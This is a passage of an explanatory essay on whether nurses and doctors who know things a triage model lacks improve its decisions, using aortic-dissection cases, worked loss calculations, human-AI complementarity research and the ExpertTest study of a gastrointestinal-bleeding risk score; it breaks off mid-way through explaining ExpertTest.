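# Whether human reviewers improve algorithmic triage when they know things the model does not

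## What triage software is given and what the reviewer can see

Triage is the sorting of people by how urgently they need attention, before anyone has fully assessed them. Emergency departments and telephone health lines use it when more people need help than staff can see at once, and child-protection agencies sort incoming reports similarly. Software now often recommends an urgency rating, which a reviewer (a nurse, doctor or call screener) sees and can accept or change. Reviewers have usually met the patient or spoken to the caller, so they may know things that nobody entered into the software. This knowledge could improve the final decision, but whether it does needs testing.

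A death in an English hospital illustrates what a human reviewer can know that a model may not. Richard, a fit 54-year-old, felt a sudden pain in his chest while lifting weights, and an ambulance took him to an emergency department. By the time a triage nurse saw him, the pain had faded to a dull ache. She recorded a pain score of 1 out of 10 and later recalled his observations as unremarkable, although she had noted a heart rate varying between 49 and 128 beats a minute. He had a history of irregular heart rhythm. But his colour and the way he was sitting worried her. "I took one look at him and thought he doesn't look well", she told investigators from HSSIB, which examines patient-safety failures in England, according to its report *Delayed recognition of acute aortic dissection*. His partner had already thought he looked "awful". Richard had an aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of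 the body's main artery, and he died early the next morning after his heart stopped on the way to a specialist centre.

The department's electronic version of the Manchester Triage System gave Richard the second-highest of five priorities, which meant that a clinician should see him within ten minutes. The nurse sent him to a low-dependency cubicle, although the Manchester manual suggests the resuscitation area for chest pain at that priority. The practitioner who treated him next, half an hour later, had no handover from her and did not learn how Richard had looked to her at 20:46. He relied on her note, examined Richard, and wrote that he "looks well". The nurse's account calls for some caution because she gave it after the death, and Richard may really have looked better by the time the practitioner saw him.

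### Urgency scales and the two ways of being wrong

Most triage scales sort patients into a few levels. In the Manchester system, the nurse picks one of 53 presentations, such as chest pain, and works through a flow chart of discriminators, such as "abrupt onset", to reach one of five categories. These run from immediate to non-urgent, and each has a target time. The encounter should normally take less than five minutes. The Emergency Severity Index, another widely used scale, also has five levels, and the Swiss scale has four.

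Under-triage means rating a case as less urgent than it is, which leaves a sick person waiting. Over-triage means rating a case as more urgent than it is, which does less visible harm by using up beds and staff that someone else needed.

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often each error happens. Sensitivity is the share of truly urgent cases that a method marks as urgent, and specificity is the share of non-urgent cases that it marks as non-urgent. If 1,000 people arrive and 50 are truly urgent, software that marks 40 of the 50 as urgent has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and has under-triaged ten people. If it also marks 190 of the other 950 as urgent, it has over-triaged 190 people and its specificity is also 80 per cent. On a five-level scale, someone must first decide which levels count as urgent. Nobody can observe true urgency when a patient arrives, so researchers usually infer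 it from what happened later, such as whether the patient needed critical care.

Lowering the cut-off for "urgent" raises sensitivity but lowers specificity. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), who reviewed 27 studies of digital triage, estimated that software-assisted triage would miss 12 to 38 fewer critical illnesses per 10,000 emergency visits and produce 45 to 120 more false alarms. These are projections from assumed cut-offs, and no hospital has observed them. Ashour and El-Banna also warn against relying on the area under the curve (AUC), the statistic developers most often report. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen urgent patient above a randomly chosen non-urgent one. Four studies of adult emergency patients gave a high pooled AUC of 0.874, but a model can rank patients well overall and still do no better than existing practice at the cut-off a hospital uses.

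### What goes into the software

The simplest tools are point scores. A clinician checks a short list of findings, awards points for those present and adds them up. The practitioner who took over Richard's care used the Wells score, which predicts a blood clot in the lung, and got zero. That counted against a clot but did not rule out a torn aorta, because the score does not assess that condition. The Manchester system uses a flow chart instead of points, but it is also limited to questions its designers chose in advance.

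Developers fit a machine-learning model to the records of many past visits with known results, so that it can predict a visit's result from its record. The inputs can include vital signs, free-text notes and the patient's earlier history. *Predicting Emergency Severity Index (ESI) level, hospital admission, and admitting ward*, by Agius, Cassar and colleagues, used 653,546 emergency visits over six years at Mater Dei Hospital in Malta to make the three predictions in its title.

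When a model is trained to predict triage level, the levels in its training data presumably come from nurses who had seen the patients. These levels therefore partly reflect what the nurses saw, even though the model's inputs do not include it. The model can learn that breathless patients of 80 tend to get a high priority, but it has no information about whether the patient now at the desk has turned grey.

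Language models, the technology behind chatbots, take text as input, such as a triage note or a written case history. Hospital + Healthcare's *Is AI better than doctors and nurses at triaging ED patients?* describes a study at a Vilnius hospital in which six doctors and 44 nurses sorted written cases into the five Manchester categories, and ChatGPT 3.5 sorted the same cases. That version is several generations old, so the scores matter little now. The design is still useful because the staff never met the patients and worked from the same text as the model.

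### Three reasons why a reviewer may know better

A reviewer who disagrees with triage software and turns out to be right can have at least three different advantages over it, all of which people tend to call clinical intuition.

A reviewer may have access to facts that nobody recorded. The standard example is pallor, and another is a relative's account. Carolyn Cooper, New Zealand's Aged Care Commissioner, investigated the death of "Mrs A", a woman in her seventies who came to an emergency department with chest pain. The doctor found her vital signs satisfactory, and her pain score was 2 out of 10. Her daughter says she told him that her mother had a very high tolerance for pain, so any pain she complained of must be severe. That information changes how a score of 2 should be read, but a pain scale can't record it. The hospital sent Mrs A home with medication for reflux. She came back the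 next day and died of an aortic dissection the following morning.

Relatives can also compare the patient with their usual state, which a single set of measurements does not allow. The Independent reported that, after three sepsis cases, Melanie Ottewill of HSSIB stressed the importance of listening to families who report "changes in how they are".

Reviewers have a different advantage when the record contains facts that the model doesn't use as inputs. Later in the evening, Richard's D-dimer, a blood marker of clotting, came back above 3,000, when the normal limit is 230. Any doctor who opened his file could see the figure, but the Wells score doesn't include it.

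A reviewer may also judge the same facts better. The junior doctor looking after Richard saw nothing obviously abnormal on his chest X-ray. The next day a radiologist reported an enlarged heart on the same film, and a widened mediastinum, the space between the lungs through which the aorta runs. The medical registrar who finally suspected a dissection did so from a colleague's description, before she had examined Richard, because she had come across a similar case. Experience seems to work similarly at the triage desk. In *Assessments Under Pressure*, Gorick, McGee and Smith (2025) interviewed 11 British triage nurses and found that nurses moved from structured to intuitive decisions as they gained experience.

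From here on, "private information" means anything relevant to the outcome that the reviewer knows and the model was not given. It includes the daughter's remark, and also the D-dimer result if the reviewer has read the file and the model lacks that field. It does not include the ability to read the same X-ray more accurately, which is a skill.

Some of the reviewer's advantages last longer than others. Developers can add a blood result to a model's inputs, and a better model may learn to read the film as well as the radiologist does. Only the unrecorded facts are unavailable to any model trained on the record, however large the model or the dataset, and even then the recorded data may partly reflect them. A patient who looks very ill often has a fast pulse too, so a model given the pulse already has part of what the nurse saw, and the reviewer can add only the rest.

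What the record covers can also change. After Richard's death, HSSIB asked the group that maintains the Manchester system to consider a new discriminator, "aortic pain". HSSIB's *Manchester Triage International Reference Group* reports that the group added it to the charts for chest pain, back pain, abdominal pain and collapse. The software now covers a suspicion that once depended on an alert nurse. Facts can go unrecorded, too. Mrs A's daughter says she told staff at both visits about a close relative who had died suddenly of an aortic aneurysm. The notes of the second visit contain no family history, and the doctor on duty did not recall hearing it. A model working from those notes would have had no information about the aneurysm.

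### What triage nurses notice

The fullest description of these unrecorded cues comes from the same Maltese hospital. In *Leveraging digital technologies to enhance patient safety*, Agius, Cassar and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 triage nurses and watched others handle 55 cases over six hours. The nurses judged urgency quickly from skin colour, facial expression and breathing pattern, often before the clinical signs were clear. When information was missing because a patient could not communicate or had arrived without records, they erred on the side of caution, which often led to over-triage. They knew the Emergency Severity Index well but sometimes departed from it because of a "gut feeling" about how ill a patient was.

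When the recommendation comes from software, such a departure is an override, meaning that the reviewer assigns a higher or lower urgency than the software recommended. The Maltese interviews suggest that not every override reflects private information. Nurses also departed from the protocol because of workflow pressure and scarce resources, which have nothing to do with how ill the patient is. Their reading of visual cues varied too, especially among less experienced staff and when they were tired. The study shows that nurses notice things the record lacks, but it has no outcome data to show how often they are right about them. One suggestion in Agius and colleagues, a log in which nurses give their reason each time they deviate, would help with this and would also move some of their private information into the record.

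A patient's appearance can also reassure a nurse. For *How triage nurses generate initial hypotheses during the first patient encounter* (2026), Noiré, Guechi and colleagues fitted ten Swiss triage nurses with forehead cameras and reviewed the footage with each nurse straight afterwards. Eight of the ten had formed a view before taking any vital signs; the other two had patients who arrived with a diagnosis from their own doctor. One nurse said that a woman with a headache had "a good colour", was not doubled over or grimacing, and was reassuring at first sight. If the nurse were using triage software, an impression like that would favour a downward override, which is dangerous if the impression is wrong. The researchers could film only stable patients who were able to consent, so their sample probably leans towards mild cases.

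### What review has to beat

Judging whether a reviewer adds value requires a comparison, and studies differ in which one they make. In the example of the 50 urgent patients, the software catches 40 on its own. A hypothetical nurse working without the software catches 38, including six of the ten it missed. For simplicity, the example assumes that over-triage stays the same throughout.

If the nurse reviews the software's ratings and together they catch 39, the software has helped the nurse. A hospital that compared only its nurses' results before and after adopting the software would report an improvement. But the software alone would have caught 40, so on these figures the review led to one fewer patient being caught. If together they catch 43, they have done better than either could alone, which is called complementarity. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*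 (2026) notes that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone call this "human-AI synergy", and that it can be seen only once the outcomes are known.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) puts the definition in terms of loss, a single number for the cost of all errors:

L(joint) < min{ L(model alone), L(person alone) }

The joint loss has to be lower than the loss of either the model or the reviewer alone. Whether a team can achieve this depends on how strong the model is and how much its information overlaps with the reviewer's. Using loss also removes the simplifying assumption about over-triage. A reviewer who moved every patient up to "urgent" would catch all 50 but be useless, and a sensible measure of loss would penalize that.

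A team can also be measured against the best combination of its two members' judgments. In the example, the software catches 40 patients and the nurse adds six others, so someone who always knew which of them to believe would catch 46. A team that catches 43 has achieved complementarity but has still missed three patients whom one of its members had spotted. Real teams don't always know which member to believe, but they can do more than choose between two judgments, since a slightly fast pulse and a slightly odd colour may each be unremarkable but alarming together. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) therefore sets its benchmark by the information available at the time of the decision, and measures how much of it the person and the model each leave unused. A low joint score can mean either that the reviewer knew nothing useful or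 that something the reviewer knew never reached the decision, as with the nurse who took one look at Richard.

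## When extra information improves the joint decision

People who defend the right to overrule a formula often cite the broken leg example from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90 per cent estimate. The formula may still be a good one, because broken legs are so rare that its designers had no reason to include them. Richard's colour was arguably the same kind of fact.

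Meehl did not think the broken-leg example proved much in clinicians' favour. He later pointed out that a broken leg is easy to verify and almost certain to keep someone from the cinema, and that few of the things a clinician notices are like that. In *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed research comparing clinicians with formulas. They concluded that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula see too many exceptions, and so make more wrong changes to its results than right ones. They thought clinicians might do better by overriding the formula less often, but nobody had yet studied this properly.

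Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, state the broken-leg case as a formal condition. The person must catch some ill patients whom the model misses and clear some healthy patients whom the model flags. One patient of each kind in ten thousand would meet this condition, but would not guarantee a gain in accuracy. Campagner and colleagues call it corrective overriding when the person rightly overrules the model, and detrimental overriding when the person overrules the model but the model was right. If the final decision always follows the two when they agree, it can differ from the model's only where they disagree, so it is more accurate than the model's exactly when corrective overrides outnumber detrimental ones.

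To make better decisions than either she or the model would make alone, a reviewer has to judge for each patient whether to override the model, and information the model lacks can help her do so. Campagner and colleagues cite a result by Peng and co-authors that a rule based only on the overall accuracy of the person and the model generally cannot outperform both.

Extra information improves the joint decision only if it predicts the outcome among patients with the same model score. The reviewer also has to notice it, give it roughly the right weight, and make few unfounded changes. An example with invented numbers shows how much each condition matters.

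### A bedside cue in 100 patients

Suppose triage software gives each of 100 patients a 10 per cent risk of deteriorating, and the score is accurate, so 10 of them deteriorate. The nurse can see a cue that the software lacks, such as grey skin. It appears in 8 of the 10 patients who deteriorate and in 9 of the 90 who don't.

| | Deteriorate | Do not deteriorate | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue present | 8 | 9 | 47% |
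| Cue absent | 2 | 81 | 2.4% |

Suppose also that failing to upgrade a patient who deteriorates does 4 units of harm and upgrading a patient needlessly does 1. For a patient whose risk of deteriorating is *p*, the average harm is 4*p* without an upgrade and 1 − *p* with one. These are equal when *p* is 20 per cent, so it makes sense to upgrade anyone above that.

The software alone upgrades nobody, because every score is 10 per cent, and the ten missed patients add up to a loss of 40. If the nurse upgrades the 17 patients with the cue, she misses two patients, for a loss of 8, and upgrades nine needlessly, for a loss of 9. Her information therefore cuts the total loss by more than half, to 17.

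Yet 9 of her 17 overrides were wrong. The software alone rated 90 of the 100 patients correctly, and her overrides lowered that to 89. She made too many exceptions by the standard that Dawes, Faust and Meehl applied, and she and the software show no synergy in the accuracy-based terms of Campagner and colleagues. Both standards treat a missed patient and a needless upgrade as equally bad. If a miss is four times as bad, a nurse's upgrades can improve the joint decision even when most of them are wrong.

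How a hospital weighs misses against needless upgrades also affects whether the cue is useful. If it thought a miss was 50 times as bad as a needless upgrade, its threshold would be about 2 per cent. It would then upgrade all 100 patients on the software's score alone, and it would still upgrade those without the cue, whose risk is 2.4 per cent. The cue would be as informative as before, but it would have no value because it could not change any patient's triage.

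Next, suppose the nurse notices the cue in only some of the patients who have it. Acting on it in all of them would lower the cost by 23 units. If she notices it in a share *s* of them, and equally often in those who later deteriorate and those who don't, the cost is 40 − 23*s*. When *s* is one half, the cost is 28.5. Missing the cue in some patients reduces the gain but never raises the cost above 40.

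The right weight depends on the cue's likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the cue is in patients who deteriorate than in those who don't. Here it appears in 80 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, so the ratio is 8. A risk of 10 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying by 8 gives odds of 8 to 9, or a risk of 47 per cent. The nurse's estimate of the ratio doesn't need to be exact, because any ratio above 2.25 raises the patient's risk above the 20 per cent threshold. A nurse who estimated 3 would make the same decision as one who estimated 30. A nurse who estimated 2 would leave the patient where the software had placed him, and the cue would not improve the decision.

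Unfounded upgrades do more damage. Suppose the nurse acts on the cue but also upgrades a share *q* of the 83 cue-free patients at random, perhaps because she is tired or the last patient like this went badly. This catches some of the two who will deteriorate, which saves 8*q*, and needlessly upgrades some of the other 81, which costs 81*q*. The total is then:

cost = 17 + 73*q*

The cost with the nurse reaches 40, the same as the software alone, when *q* is about 0.32, or roughly 26 extra patients. If she also notices only half of the cues, the gain disappears at about 13 extra patients. A nurse with strong, real information can therefore be worse than no nurse, and checking whether her information is real would not reveal this. Such noise is plausible, given that the Maltese nurses departed from protocol under workflow pressure. However, random upgrades are the worst case, since some of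 a real nurse's other hunches would presumably be better than chance.

The example compares the joint decision only with the software alone. Whether the joint decision also beats the nurse alone depends on the other patients in the waiting room, whose scores differ, so the software can help rank them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The cue in the example had a likelihood ratio of 8 among patients with the same score. Nurses learn how often a patient with a grey colour is seriously ill from all the patients they have seen, mostly without knowing the scores, so they don't learn the ratio among patients with the same score.

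Suppose that 8 is the cue's ratio among patients in general, and that the software already has the pulse and blood pressure, which tend to be abnormal in grey patients. The score of 10 per cent already reflects most of what the grey colour indicates. If the cue's ratio is only 2 once those readings are known, the correct odds are 2 to 9, or a risk of 18 per cent, which is just below the threshold. A nurse who still applies the full 8 counts some of the evidence twice, arrives at 47 per cent and upgrades the patient, even though she saw a real sign and remembered its strength correctly.

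The extra loss is small here because a risk of 18 per cent is close to the 20 per cent threshold. For 100 such patients, upgrading everyone would give a total loss of about 82, and upgrading nobody about 73. If the score had already reflected all of the cue, the true risk would be 10 per cent, and the totals would be 90 and 40.

The general name for this mistake is correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* contains a mathematical model of its cost and cites an experiment with radiologists, among other studies, as evidence that people make it. In the model there is some unknown quantity, such as how ill a patient is, and a large number of small, noisy cues about it. The person sees some of the cues and the AI sees some, and each takes an average. The more cues they see,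 the more precise their estimate. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The person then combines the two estimates, weighting each by its precision, as if λ were zero. The expected squared error of the result is:

L = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ_0 + τ_H + τ_A

Here τ_H and τ_A are the precisions of the person's and the AI's estimates, and τ_0 is the precision of what anyone would know beforehand. The first term is the loss the person would have if the two estimates were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. If all three precisions equal 1, the person alone and the AI alone each have a loss of 0.50, and the formulas give the following joint losses.

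| Share of the AI's cues that the person already has | Joint loss if the person allows for the overlap | Joint loss if the person ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| 75% | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.49 | 0.53 |

A reviewer who allows for the overlap between their information and the model's always improves the joint decision. A reviewer who ignores it still improves the decision when the overlap is 50 per cent, makes no difference at 75 per cent, and at 90 per cent produces a worse decision than either the reviewer or the model would alone. Most of the benefit is lost because greater overlap leaves less new information to add, and counting the shared information twice removes the rest.

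The results also depend on how good the AI is. When it shares less than half of its cues with the person, even a weak AI helps her. With a somewhat larger overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse than they would be without it, a better one leads to joint decisions that are better than either could make alone, and a very good one does best without her. When the overlap is larger still, whichever of the two is more precise should work alone.

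*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* concludes from this that automation will eventually outperform collaboration if AI improves and people keep neglecting correlation. The argument is that an improving AI draws more cues from the same pool, so λ stays about the same while τ_A rises. But the pool may have too few cues for the AI to become precise enough. If half of the AI's cues are also available to the person, and the person's precision equals the prior precision, the AI must be about 1.4 times as precise as the person to do better alone. Triage software that works from a few vital signs and a short note could run out of cues before reaching that precision, and this becomes more likely as more of the relevant evidence is missing from the record.

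Agreement between the two sources can be very informative when they are separate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70 per cent of those who have it and 1 per cent of those who don't. A flag from either one alone means only a 6.5 per cent chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83 per cent. But if the doctor's flag rested on exactly the same evidence as the AI's, the chance would still be 6.5 per cent. A reviewer who sees two flags therefore needs to know whether they rest on the same evidence.

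### When nobody knows how good the other source is

The calculations so far assume that somebody knows the relevant numbers. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) drops part of that assumption. Its decision-maker knows how reliable her own judgment is, and she can see how the AI's predictions relate to hers because predictions are easy to collect and compare. She doesn't know how closely the AI's predictions follow the truth, because true outcomes are slow or expensive to obtain. She assumes only that they follow it to some minimum degree. Byun and Wilder ask whether she can find a rule that uses the AI and is no worse than her own judgment in every situation she considers possible, and better in at least one.

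The answer depends on whether the two tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, so that the AI tends to be too low when she is too high, a rule of this sort exists. She takes the AI's prediction, subtracts the part she could have predicted from her own, and adjusts her estimate by a cautious fraction of what is left. If the errors are positively correlated, the rule exists only when:

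γ < δ × Var(φ_H | θ) / Var(φ_H)

On the left, γ is the largest covariance she considers possible between her errors and the AI's. On the right, δ is the smallest covariance she considers possible between the AI's predictions and the truth, θ. The fraction is the share of the variation in her own predictions, φ_H, that is error. If that share is a fifth, γ must be less than a fifth of δ. For a given δ, the more accurate her predictions are, the less the AI's errors can covary with hers.

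Byun and Wilder call the result complementarity, but they compare the joint decision only with the person alone, which is a weaker test than beating both the person and the software. The algebra also holds with the roles reversed. A hospital may know from years of data how well its software performs but have little idea how much its nurses' impressions are worth. It can still be confident that review will help if nurses and software make mistakes on different patients, or in opposite directions on the same ones. Richard's low pain score could have misled both a nurse and a program, but only the nurse saw his colour.

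Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of GPT-5, a language model that OpenAI has since replaced. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.96 on a set of 7,383 human forecasts of events and time series, and 0.22 on forecasts of the results of 43 social-science survey experiments. They then tried prompts intended to make the model disagree usefully, such as requests for contrarian reasoning. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task turned the correlation negative. In that case, the combined forecast's error was about 6 per cent lower than that of the best forecast from the human predictions alone.

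A forecaster and a language model have probably drawn on much of the same material, which is a reason to expect their errors to coincide. A nurse who can see the patient has at least one source of information that the software lacks, so her errors may be less closely tied to the software's. The forecasting data can't show whether they are, and a hospital can find out only by collecting outcomes. Those outcomes would also make it much easier to combine her predictions with the software's. Byun and Wilder prove that a decision-maker who knows the full relationship between both predictions and the truth can benefit from any information that is not completely redundant.

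### What experiments have found on average

Theory shows that a gain is possible, and experiments test whether people achieve one. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*), but worse by 0.23 than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

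The average combines gains and losses, which *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports from the same analysis. When the person was better than the AI, the combination outperformed both, with a *g* of 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One possible explanation is that people who were good at a task could also tell when to take the AI's advice, while people who were worse than the AI overruled it too often. The type of task also mattered. According to MIT Sloan, where Malone works, combinations were more promising for creating content, whereas triage is a decision task.

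Those experiments used systems that are now several years old, and most did not involve generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. Its October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35.

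Only the second of these figures bears on whether a reviewer adds anything, and there is much less evidence behind it, because only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The results also vary greatly between experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues checked their agents' work on samples of only 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. The benchmark is also demanding, because the better performer is chosen after the results are in, so its score partly reflects luck.

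Neither headline average separates experiments in which the person knew something the AI didn't from those in which both had the same information. If the person knows nothing extra and the AI is better at the task, most changes the person makes will be for the worse, so a negative average is unsurprising. The 2026 analysis also excludes experiments with simple predictive models and rule-based aids, which many triage desks use. The averages are good evidence that adding a person does not automatically improve a decision, but they are little evidence of what happens when the reviewer has information the model lacks, such as a nurse who can see that a patient has turned grey.

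One of the newer findings does fit the theory. Combinations in which the person and the AI handled different parts of a task came closer to beating both the person alone and the AI alone, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that this comparison is exploratory and can't establish a cause. In triage, the nurse might record what she sees and the software might work out how much it should change the estimated risk. The nurse would then no longer do the weighting, which is where double counting happens. This would help only with cues that someone had thought to put on the form, so it would not help with broken-leg cues, which by definition nobody anticipated.

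### Why a tally of correct overrides misleads

A hospital that logs overrides of its triage software can't judge their value just by looking up what happened to each patient and counting how often the reviewer was right. In the worked example, the nurse was wrong in 9 of 17 overrides and still saved more than half the cost. That calculation also assumed that the hospital knew every patient's true outcome, which it usually doesn't.

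A decision often determines which outcomes can be observed, a problem statisticians call selective labels. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives the example of a doctor deciding whether to take a biopsy, when nobody can observe whether the patient has the disease unless she takes one. Guo and colleagues score such decisions by giving every patient without a biopsy the same fixed value, between that of a biopsy that finds disease and that of one that doesn't. The score can then be calculated without the missing outcomes, but it doesn't distinguish a missed disease from a biopsy rightly avoided, which is the distinction people most want to measure in triage.

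Suppose that the 10 patients in the worked example had a torn aorta, and that only upgraded patients get the scan that would reveal it. The hospital learns that 8 of the nurse's 17 upgrades were right. It learns nothing about the other 83 patients unless they come back or someone traces them, so it may well conclude that she missed nobody. It also can't tell whether a grey colour signals higher risk, because the scan results would look the same if the 83 patients she didn't upgrade also had a 47 per cent risk.

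Downward overrides are even harder to check. If the software rates a patient as urgent and the nurse disagrees, the patient may go home without the test that would have shown the nurse was wrong. The decision to send Mrs A home after her first visit would look correct in a database that ended at discharge. The error appears in her record only because she came back the next day.

Selective labels also limit methods more careful than a tally. Guo and colleagues propose treating people's decisions as a proxy for their private knowledge and testing whether those decisions help predict the outcome beyond what the model's inputs predict. However, the test still needs outcomes for patients who received each decision.

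Complete follow-up would not solve everything, because an override can change the outcome used to judge it. Suppose the hospital follows all 100 patients, and the 17 whom the nurse upgrades get prompt treatment. Eight of them would have deteriorated without it, but treatment prevents this in six. The records then show 2 deteriorations among the 17 upgraded patients, or 12 per cent, which is below the 20 per cent threshold and close to the software's original 10 per cent. Judged by these records, 15 of the 17 overrides look needless, even though six of those 15 prevented a deterioration and the nurse was right about eight patients in all.

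The error can carry over into the next version of the software. If a developer added the cue to the model's inputs and trained it on these records, the model would estimate grey patients' risk at 12 per cent and assign them to wait. Their true risk without prompt treatment is 47 per cent.

Missing outcomes tend to make the reviewer look better than she is by hiding her misses, while successful treatment tends to make her look worse because her best upgrades then appear to be mistakes. There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

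In a randomized trial, researchers don't have to classify each override as right or wrong. If a hospital randomly assigns patients to receive either a reviewed rating or the software's unchanged rating, it can compare the total harm in the two groups, as long as it follows up everyone in the same way, including those sent home. Hospitals are reluctant to let software triage patients with nobody checking it, so a trial is more likely to compare nurses who have the software with nurses who don't. That comparison can't show whether nurses improve on the software's ratings.

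## Emergency physicians and a risk score for gastrointestinal bleeding

When a patient comes to an emergency department vomiting blood or passing black stools, the bleeding may stop by itself or may need urgent treatment. The doctor has to decide whether to admit the patient or send them home, often without knowing where the blood is coming from. An endoscopy, in which a specialist passes a camera into the gut, would usually show the source, but it is invasive and expensive, especially at short notice. A risk score can help with the decision, and two papers by the same researchers at MIT and Yale examine what doctors can add to the score. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test of whether the doctors knew something that the score lacked. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) uses data on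 the same patients to work out which decisions a hospital could automate and which it should leave to a doctor.

### The score and the patients

Researchers in the United Kingdom created the Glasgow-Blatchford Score in 2000 from the data of 1,748 patients, according to *Risk stratification and scoring systems in upper and lower gastrointestinal bleeding*. Staff can calculate it without an endoscopy, from nine characteristics: blood urea, haemoglobin, systolic blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has liver disease, heart failure or black stools, or has fainted. The score runs from 0 to 23, and a higher score means a greater risk that the patient will need a transfusion or a procedure to stop the bleeding, or will die within 30 days. Most guidelines recommend outpatient care for patients who score 0 or 1. *A Review of Risk Scores within Upper Gastrointestinal Bleeding* (Orpen-Palmer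 and Stanley, 2023) reports that this range best identifies very low-risk patients.

Alur and colleagues studied the records of 3,617 patients with signs of gastrointestinal bleeding who came to three hospitals in one large academic health system between 2014 and 2018. About 42 per cent had an adverse outcome, meaning that they needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and returned with bleeding within 30 days. The researchers treated each admission as a doctor's prediction of an adverse outcome, and each discharge as a prediction that there would not be one.

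Strictly speaking, these doctors were not reviewing software. Alur and colleagues do not report whether a doctor had worked out the score before deciding, and every joint decision in the two papers was calculated from the records. The decision also comes later than front-desk triage, because measuring urea and haemoglobin requires a blood test. But the doctors had spoken to and examined their patients, so they had the kind of knowledge that could improve on a score.

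### Doctors against the score

The simplest comparison is between the doctors' decisions and a rule that admits everyone whose score is above some cut-off. The percentages below come from Alur and colleagues. The last two columns follow from those percentages if 420 of every 1,000 patients have an adverse outcome.

| Rule | Admitted | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed per 1,000 | Needlessly admitted per 1,000 |
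|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% | 4 | 441 |
| Score above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% | 4 | 470 |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% | 8 | 389 |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% | 13 | 331 |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% | 113 | 93 |

The doctors made the right decision for 55 per cent of patients, whereas sending everybody home would have been right for 58 per cent. Admitting only patients who scored above 7 would have been right for 79 per cent, the highest accuracy of any cut-off. Compared with the doctors, that rule avoids about 350 needless admissions per 1,000 patients but misses about 110 more people who need care. Anyone who thinks a missed patient is more than about three times as bad as a needless admission should prefer the doctors' decisions.

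A cut-off of 2 compares better with the doctors. It avoids about 110 needless admissions for roughly eight extra misses, so it does less harm than the doctors unless a miss is at least 13 times as bad as a needless admission. That threshold is approximate, because rounding a sensitivity of 97 or 99 per cent by half a point changes it considerably. At the most cautious cut-off, the score has the same sensitivity as the doctors but slightly worse specificity, 19 per cent against 24. The score is therefore more accurate than the doctors only at cut-offs that miss more patients.

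An admission also counts as "needless" if the patient stayed in hospital only for a transfusion, because the outcome does not include transfusions. The score's designers meant it to predict transfusions too, so the table probably understates the specificity of both the doctors and the score.

### How ExpertTest works

A person can predict worse than an algorithm and still have information the algorithm lacks. Alur and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data in which the outcome is the sum of a recorded number, an unrecorded number and random noise. The algorithm has only the recorded number but uses it perfectly. The expert has both numbers but uses only their signs, and she adds random errors. Her mean squared error is 2.67, twice the algorithm's 1.33, and the best linear rescaling of her predictions lowers it only to 1.92. Her predictions still contain information about the unrecorded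 number that no algorithm could extract from the recorded one.

A comparison of accuracy can't detect such information, so the researchers test for it directly. They start from the hypothesis that the doctors add nothing:

H₀: Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

Y is the patient's outcome, Ŷ is the doctor's decision and X is the set of nine inputs. The hypothesis, Y ⊥ Ŷ | X, is that the outcome and the decision are independent given the inputs. This means that among patients with the same nine inputs, those whom doctors admit have adverse outcomes at the same rate as those they send home. If the data contradict the hypothesis, the doctors' decisions contain information about the outcome that the inputs do not.

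The test, called ExpertTest, has four steps.

1. Pair patients whose nine inputs are identical or as close as possible, and keep a chosen number of pairs.
2. Calculate the loss from the doctors' real decisions on these patients, which in this study is the share of decisions that were wrong.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, if it lands heads, swap the two patients' decisions. Recalculate the loss, and repeat the whole exercise 1,000 times.
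4. Count how many of the 1,000 shuffled datasets have a loss as low as the real one. If hardly any do, reject the hypothesis.

Suppose doctors admitted one of two patients with identical inputs and sent the other home. If the doctors knew only those inputs, which patient they admitted was a matter of chance, and swapping the two decisions is as likely to reduce the number of errors as to increase it. A swap would add one missed patient and one needless admission if only the admitted patient went on to need a procedure, and would remove one error of each kind if only the patient sent home did. Swapping doesn't change the number of errors when both patients had the same decision or the same outcome.

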